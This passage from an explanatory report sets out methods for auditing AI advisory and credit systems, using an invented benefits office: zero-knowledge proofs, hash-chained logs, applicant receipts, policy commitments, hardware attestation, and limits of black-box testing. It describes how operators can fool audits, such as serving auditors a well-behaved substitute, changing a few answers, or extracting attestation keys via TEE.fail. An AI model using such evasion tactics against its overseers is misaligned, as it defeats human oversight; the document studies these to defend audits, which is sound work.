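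The operator might also hand over only favourable cases. *ZK-SR117* (2026) addresses this for banks by using a one-time number to determine which cases enter the test. In a demonstration on 32,768 real mortgage applications, the method proved the gap in approval rates between groups to within 0.0029 of the true figure, using 32 batches that each took under four seconds to prove. The paper only proposes its calibration test and the full protection against selective samples, so both have less support than the approval-rate result.

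### Innocent errors and proofs of training

A failed check does not show why the model's confidence is wrong. Confidential Guardian assumes that the operator calibrated the model beforehand, but an honest operator may have calibrated it badly. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of manipulation.

They suggest that a zero-knowledge proof of training could rule out some kinds of tampering, but in 2025 they considered this feasible only for simple models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Proving a 512-token challenge took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, and checking a proof took less than half a second. These times are for one challenge, not a complete training run. Even a complete proof would show only how the operator trained the model, not why the operator chose that data or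 method.

### The cost of large models

For the loan model, each proof took 0.42 seconds on a laptop, so all 9,000 reference cases would take about an hour. For a model that estimates age from photos of faces, Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds per case. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take about 92 hours, and the full reference set of 4,741 would take 18 days.

Later systems are faster, but their reported times come with caveats. *Sable* (2026) proves a language model's work on a sequence of about 4,000 tokens in about 92 seconds, after a set-up of about 24 minutes. At that speed, 1,000 cases would take about 26 hours. However, it does not yet have a zero-knowledge mode, so it does not offer the secrecy that Confidential Guardian promises. *NanoZK* (2026) reports about two minutes for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but labels that figure as a projection from measurements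 on smaller models.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a way to reduce the auditor's work. In the simplest version, the auditor draws the cases, the operator marks each recommendation right or wrong, and the auditor rechecks a few at random. Suppose an operator knew that its adviser was right in 88% of the declined cases but reported 60%. The operator would have to mark at least 28% of the cases falsely, and ten random rechecks would catch at least one false mark about 96% of the time.

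To detect a misstatement half as large, the auditor needs about twice as many rechecks but four times as many cases. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor needs this larger sample when the cases come from the real world, unless the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. The method therefore saves specialists' time but does not make a rare group easier to find. Honest specialists may also disagree. If the two sides' markings differ in 2% of cases, a ten-point margin for detecting false claims shrinks to six. The paper discusses calibration as one application, but its results are theoretical.

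For the invented benefits office, testing the 200 declined files directly would be far simpler than any of these proofs. The specialists would need about 100 hours to review every file once, at half an hour per file. The office rents its model and does not have the parameters, so only the developer could produce a proof, and a single customer could hardly insist on one. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for a bank that owns a small credit model and will not let an outsider run it.

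## Obtaining evidence the operator cannot alter or stage

The specialists who review the invented benefits office's declined cases depend on the office for the files, the logs and the running adviser. An office that wanted to mislead them could do so in four ways:

| What the operator does | Countermeasure | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a record afterwards | A tamper-evident log | That the record was true when the software wrote it |
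| Leaves a case out of the records | Receipts that applicants hold | Anything about cases for which nobody received a receipt |
| Shows a policy that was not in force | A commitment in advance, and attestation by hardware | That the committed policy was complete, and that the hardware is sound |
| Gives the auditor different answers from everyone else | Comparison with ordinary use | That no small or rare differences exist |

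Most of these countermeasures have to be in place before the audit period starts, because an auditor cannot make existing logs trustworthy afterwards. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records.

### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, a file with one altered digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The office could build a log as follows:

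1. As the adviser handles each case, its software writes a record with the input, the recommendation, the confidence figure, the cause of any non-answer, the time and a long random number.
2. The software adds the hash of the previous record, which links the records in a chain.
3. It calculates the new record's hash.
4. At the end of each day, it joins all the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left.
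5. The office publishes the root in a place it does not control, such as a public register.

If someone edits record 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 501. The office could quickly change record 501 and every record after it to match, but the root would then differ from the one it had published.

The random number protects applicants. Without it, someone who suspected that a neighbour had 14,000 in savings could hash a few thousand likely records and see whether one matched.

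The root also lets the auditor check one record without seeing the others. Suppose the log has four records, A to D, and the auditor wants to check C. The office supplies C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, and then hashes that result together with the joint hash of A and B. If the final hash equals the published root, C is in the log unchanged. This proof of inclusion requires two hashes from the office for a log of four records and one more each time the log doubles, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records requires 20.

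The office can still edit a record before it publishes that day's root, so more frequent publication leaves less time for tampering. It could also send one root to the auditor and another to everyone else, so a single public register is better than a private email. Hashing only preserves what was logged, so it doesn't help if the record was false from the start, for example if the software logged a residence refusal as "low confidence".

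### Receipts for missing records

An auditor could verify every hash in the log without learning that 100 applications had never been entered, because the log would look the same if the office had never received them. Evidence of the missing applications has to come from someone else who knows they existed.

The office could print a receipt on every decision letter, as a code containing the record's hash, the time and the office's digital signature. An applicant, or an advice charity acting for one, could later ask the office for a proof of inclusion. If the office could not supply one, the receipt would be signed evidence that the record was missing or altered. Caseworkers could hold receipts too, but they are less independent because they work for the office.

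The signature also protects the office from outsiders who may have reasons to cheat. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies group audits in which some members submit false results to shift the total. Nobody can invent a missing case if every complaint must include a receipt that only the office could have signed.

Suppose the office changed or omitted 1% of its records. By the rule of three, an auditor who checked 300 random receipts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If the office had tampered with only 0.1% of its records, the same check would have about a 26% chance of finding one, and the auditor would need to check about 3,000 receipts to reach 95%.

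The sample has to be random, because an office that wanted to hide cases would pick those of applicants unlikely to keep a letter. The auditor should contact applicants instead of waiting for volunteers, and take their names from a list that does not depend on the log, such as a register of incoming post. A decision letter without a receipt should count as a violation. The check would still miss an applicant who appeared on no list and never received a letter.

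### Committing to a policy in advance

If an office shows its policy only when the auditor asks, it could have written the policy that morning. It can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment, which Confidential Guardian uses to hold a lender's model fixed. On 1 October, the invented office puts its system prompt, filters, thresholds and routing rules into one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash. In January it gives the auditor the file and the number. If together they produce the published hash, the auditor knows that the file has not changed since 1 October. The office has done this without showing the public its rule on disputed residence status.

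The random number is needed here too, because if the file contained only the abstention threshold, anyone could hash the 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100% and see which one matched.

An office could abuse this method by committing to ten policies and revealing only the most flattering one. To prevent this, the public register should number the commitments and record when each policy starts and ends, and the office should have to reveal all of them to the auditor. The office could also leave a filter out of the file or never use the file. To detect this, the auditor can check the log against the policy. If the policy set the abstention threshold at 60% but the November log contains abstentions at 65%, the office was applying some other rule.

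Publishing the whole policy wouldn't prove that the operator uses it either, because someone can change the system prompt without authorisation. VentureBeat quotes a statement from xAI that somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the bot made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. According to Neowin (2025), the change circumvented xAI's review process for prompts, and the company did not disclose who was responsible. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

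xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Readers can now comment on each change that xAI posts there, but they cannot tell whether the bot runs on the same text. An employee who bypassed the review process again could alter the live prompt and leave the public copy untouched. Users noticed the May change because Grok's replies were so strange. They would have been much less likely to notice a threshold that moved from 60% to 70%. Black-box identity tests would not settle the question, because an authorised change to a prompt can alter the outputs just as much as a secret one.

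### Attestation by hardware

To prove which policy is running, the office needs evidence from the computer that runs it. Some processors can supply this through attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor, in a form that is meant to be impossible to copy.
2. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
3. It signs the hash with the secret key.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

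The signature covers only what the processor hashed. If the adviser fetched its system prompt from a database after starting, the office could change the prompt without affecting the attestation. The approved software should therefore either contain the policy or reject any policy that does not match the published commitment.

Apple already uses attestation on a large scale. Its Private Cloud Compute handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a device encrypts each request so that it can be read only by servers whose attested software appears in a public, tamper-evident log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it. In October 2024 it released tools that let outside researchers inspect each release and check the log's consistency, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares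 Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Because every customer's device makes the same check, Apple would find it hard to show researchers one program and run another for the public.

Users still have to trust Apple heavily, since it designs the processors and approves the software. An outside observer monitors Apple's checks on new servers, but researchers may wait up to 90 days to inspect software that is already in use. In 2026, Apple began to extend the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software there and that the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. These servers use NVIDIA processors, so users must also trust another manufacturer's hardware.

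To protect privacy, Private Cloud Compute deletes each request after answering it. That would work badly for benefits advice, because nobody could later find out what the adviser had recommended to a particular applicant. The hypothetical office would need attested software that also wrote to a tamper-evident log.

### What an attested audit costs

The audit itself can also run on attested hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions, so neither sees what the other loaded. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash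 and signs a record linking the prompt and answer to the audit score. An operator therefore could not pass the audit with one model and serve a different one from the enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs language models:

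| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 instead of 48, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. If 1,000 test applications needed 1,000 tokens each, the enclave would take about six days and cost $58, while the GPU would take 83 minutes and cost $1.20.

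A benefits office could afford $58. The enclave's limited memory is a more serious problem, because it forced the researchers to use a compressed model. That model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, so an audit of it would be weak evidence about the full one. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times that of normal use, but they did not test this.

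An auditor who accepts an attestation trusts the hardware's manufacturer, which was Amazon in this experiment. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware would reduce reliance on any one of them, but a flaw in one product could then expose the model or the questions. Operators may also have physical access to the machines, if they keep them in their own buildings. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An operator with such a key could sign a false statement. A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on a manufacturer, but it is still too slow for most large models.

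Lu and colleagues point out that attestation also needs the provider's cooperation. The invented office could attest to its own prompt and thresholds, but only the developer could attest to the model.

### What black-box tests cannot prove

An auditor who tests the adviser directly does not depend on the office's records, but operators can often recognise an auditor's requests, and the office may treat them differently from its caseworkers' requests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scams it found. The regulators then saw a much cleaner platform than they otherwise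 would have.

An operator may need to change very few answers to pass a test. Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and allows a gap of ten percentage points between their approval rates. The system approves 120 people in one group (60%) and 98 in the other (49%), so it fails by one point. If the operator changes two rejections to approvals, the second rate becomes 50% and the system passes. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues prove that the number of changes needed is at least the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, here 0.01 × 200 = 2.

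A calibration result is harder to fake, because the operator has to know which recommendations are wrong. In the earlier example of 336 right answers out of 400, staff would have to find and correct 12 errors to reach the agreed minimum of 87%. An office that employs benefits specialists could still do this.

Asking more questions would not help an auditor whose only source of answers is an interface that the operator provides. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that such an auditor cannot detect any manipulation that meets the required standard. If the operator gives the auditor a well-behaved substitute for the real system, the answers are exactly those that an honest operator with a good system would give. The audit then establishes only that the interface complies, not how the system that other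 people use behaves.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider an operator that changes its model after the audit but keeps the answers it has already given, in case the auditor asks again. If the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, its answers on the 400 audited cases do not limit how it treats any other case. They prove that under these conditions no method of choosing questions gives better protection than picking them at random, and conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

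Both proofs concern yes-or-no decisions and gaps between groups, and they assume an operator determined to cheat. They do not show that random testing is useless with an honest or careless operator. But the argument about substitutes applies equally to confidence figures and citations.

### Comparing two sources

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend comparing the audit interface with a source the operator cannot manipulate, such as the screen that ordinary users see. The comparison can work even if the two sometimes differ for innocent reasons. Suppose the benefits adviser gives a different recommendation on 5% of applications when someone enters them twice. If the auditor enters 200 applications through both the audit interface and a caseworker's screen, about ten should differ. Sixteen or more would differ in only about 4% of audits where the office had altered nothing. If the office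 had altered 10% of the answers it gave the auditor, about 28 would differ, and the auditor would almost certainly notice.

The auditor must independently measure the 5% rate at which recommendations normally change. If the office claimed that the rate was 15%, and the auditor believed it, 28 differences would not raise suspicion. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an operator that can influence this figure can hide its manipulation completely. In their experiment on census data, the comparison detected manipulation 70% of the time with as few as 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries.

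An auditor can also keep some information from the operator. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines auditors who already know the right answers to some cases, which helps them detect manipulation as long as the operator does not know which cases these are. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues instead hide the whole test inside a larger set of cases. The operator has to answer every case in the set and cannot change its answers later. The auditor then reads only the answers that belong to the test, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of looking up database entries without revealing which ones.

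Suppose the operator in the approval example had to answer 4,000 applications, and the auditor secretly used a random 400 of them. Changing two answers would no longer be enough to pass, because the gap varies by several points between random samples of 400. To be 95% sure of passing, the operator would have to change about 170 of the 4,000 answers. If the test included 20 applications whose normal answers the auditor had already seen through an ordinary account, the auditor would have about a 59% chance of finding at least one changed answer among them. With two changes in a known set of 400, the chance would be about 10%.

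### Ordinary accounts, evaluators and staff

An auditor can obtain evidence from people as well as from software:

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts | What users actually receive | Does not explain why |
| Evaluators placed inside the company | Changes as they happen, and the reasons for them | The company decides which systems and meetings they see |
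| Staff interviews | Where practice differs from the written procedure | Staff may forget, or fear their managers |
| Protected whistleblowers | Matters the auditor never thought to ask about | Somebody has to come forward |

Testing through ordinary accounts is the best protection against special treatment by the operator, but in the invented example only caseworkers can open the adviser. The auditor could pick caseworkers at random each week and ask them to enter test applications on their own screens. A senior official would have to authorise this, so that nobody mistook a test for fraud or paid an applicant who does not exist. The technical team that runs the adviser should not know the test dates.

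Evaluators inside a company, such as those Anthropic offered to admit in September 2026, can see a change on the day somebody makes it. They could watch the office replace its policy file and note the time, which an auditor arriving months later could not. But evaluators who work beside the same people every day may become reluctant to accuse them, so the evaluators' employer should rotate them. A small benefits office hardly needs a permanent evaluator, but it could accept several unannounced visits a year.

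Brundage and colleagues say that auditors of frontier AI companies should be able to interview staff. The auditor should interview each person who edits the prompt separately, without managers present, and ask when the threshold last changed. If two engineers remember a change in November and the public register has no commitment for that month, the auditor knows which month to investigate. An interview is weak evidence on its own because people misremember dates.

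A whistleblower might reveal a second database of cases that the official log leaves out. An employee's dated copy of the live prompt would be especially useful, because the auditor could compare it with the policy the office later discloses. But an auditor should not treat the absence of whistleblowers as a good sign, because employees may not know about a problem or may be afraid to report it.

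Legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the Act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Neither law would clearly protect a caseworker who reported that a benefits office had misdescribed its abstentions, so the office's contract with the auditor should give staff a confidential way to contact the auditor and forbid retaliation.

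### Security and trade secrets

Operators often object that an auditor with deep access could leak or steal valuable information. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to make this objection specific. Their report comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and draws on 39 experts. Google supported the project, but the report does not necessarily represent Google's views.

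The taskforce uses three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators have only black-box access. At the middle level, they get partial access to the model's internals and can read system prompts and other settings. At the highest, they can examine the weights and training data. The report rates how much each kind of access would help someone steal the model, bypass its safeguards or cause other harm. Four of the seven ratings for access that lets evaluators alter the model's internals are "high", while none of the five for access to settings such as system prompts is above "medium".

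These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They still weaken the case for hiding a prompt from an auditor, who only needs to read it. The report covers evaluators of closed frontier models and excludes government regulators and specialised applications, so it was not written for a benefits office. But the office could adopt many of its safeguards, including:

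- access only to what the agreed test requires;
- a secure environment from which the auditor cannot export files;
- passwords that expire automatically;
- a contractual duty to destroy confidential data afterwards.

Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators and developers to agree on common terms for access, develop shared security practices, and update the risk ratings as they learn from incidents.

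One safeguard they recommend, logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, could undermine an audit by showing the operator exactly which cases the auditor was examining. The operator could then behave as Meta reportedly did with the Japanese regulators' searches. A third party could keep the session logs until the audit ended and open them earlier only if someone suspected a leak.

The office can keep a tamper-evident log and still protect applicants' privacy by deleting their details when the legal retention period ends. It stores the records in an ordinary database and puts only their hashes in the log. When it deletes a record, it also deletes the random number that was hashed with it. The remaining hash then reveals nothing about the applicant, and the rest of the log still passes every check. If the office deletes a record early, the auditor will find a hash with no matching record and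 can ask why.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union limited the use of trade secrecy. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not.

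A company that regards part of this explanation as a trade secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws from denying access whenever a trade secret is involved.

This right belongs to the person affected, so the invented office's auditor could not rely on it. It also covers only automated decisions with significant effects, and the adviser just makes recommendations. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. So if caseworkers almost always followed the adviser, an applicant in the EU might be able to demand an explanation. If the office replied that the adviser had not been confident enough to advise, the authority could ask for the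 logged confidence figure and the policy the office had committed to on 1 October, and check the reply against them.
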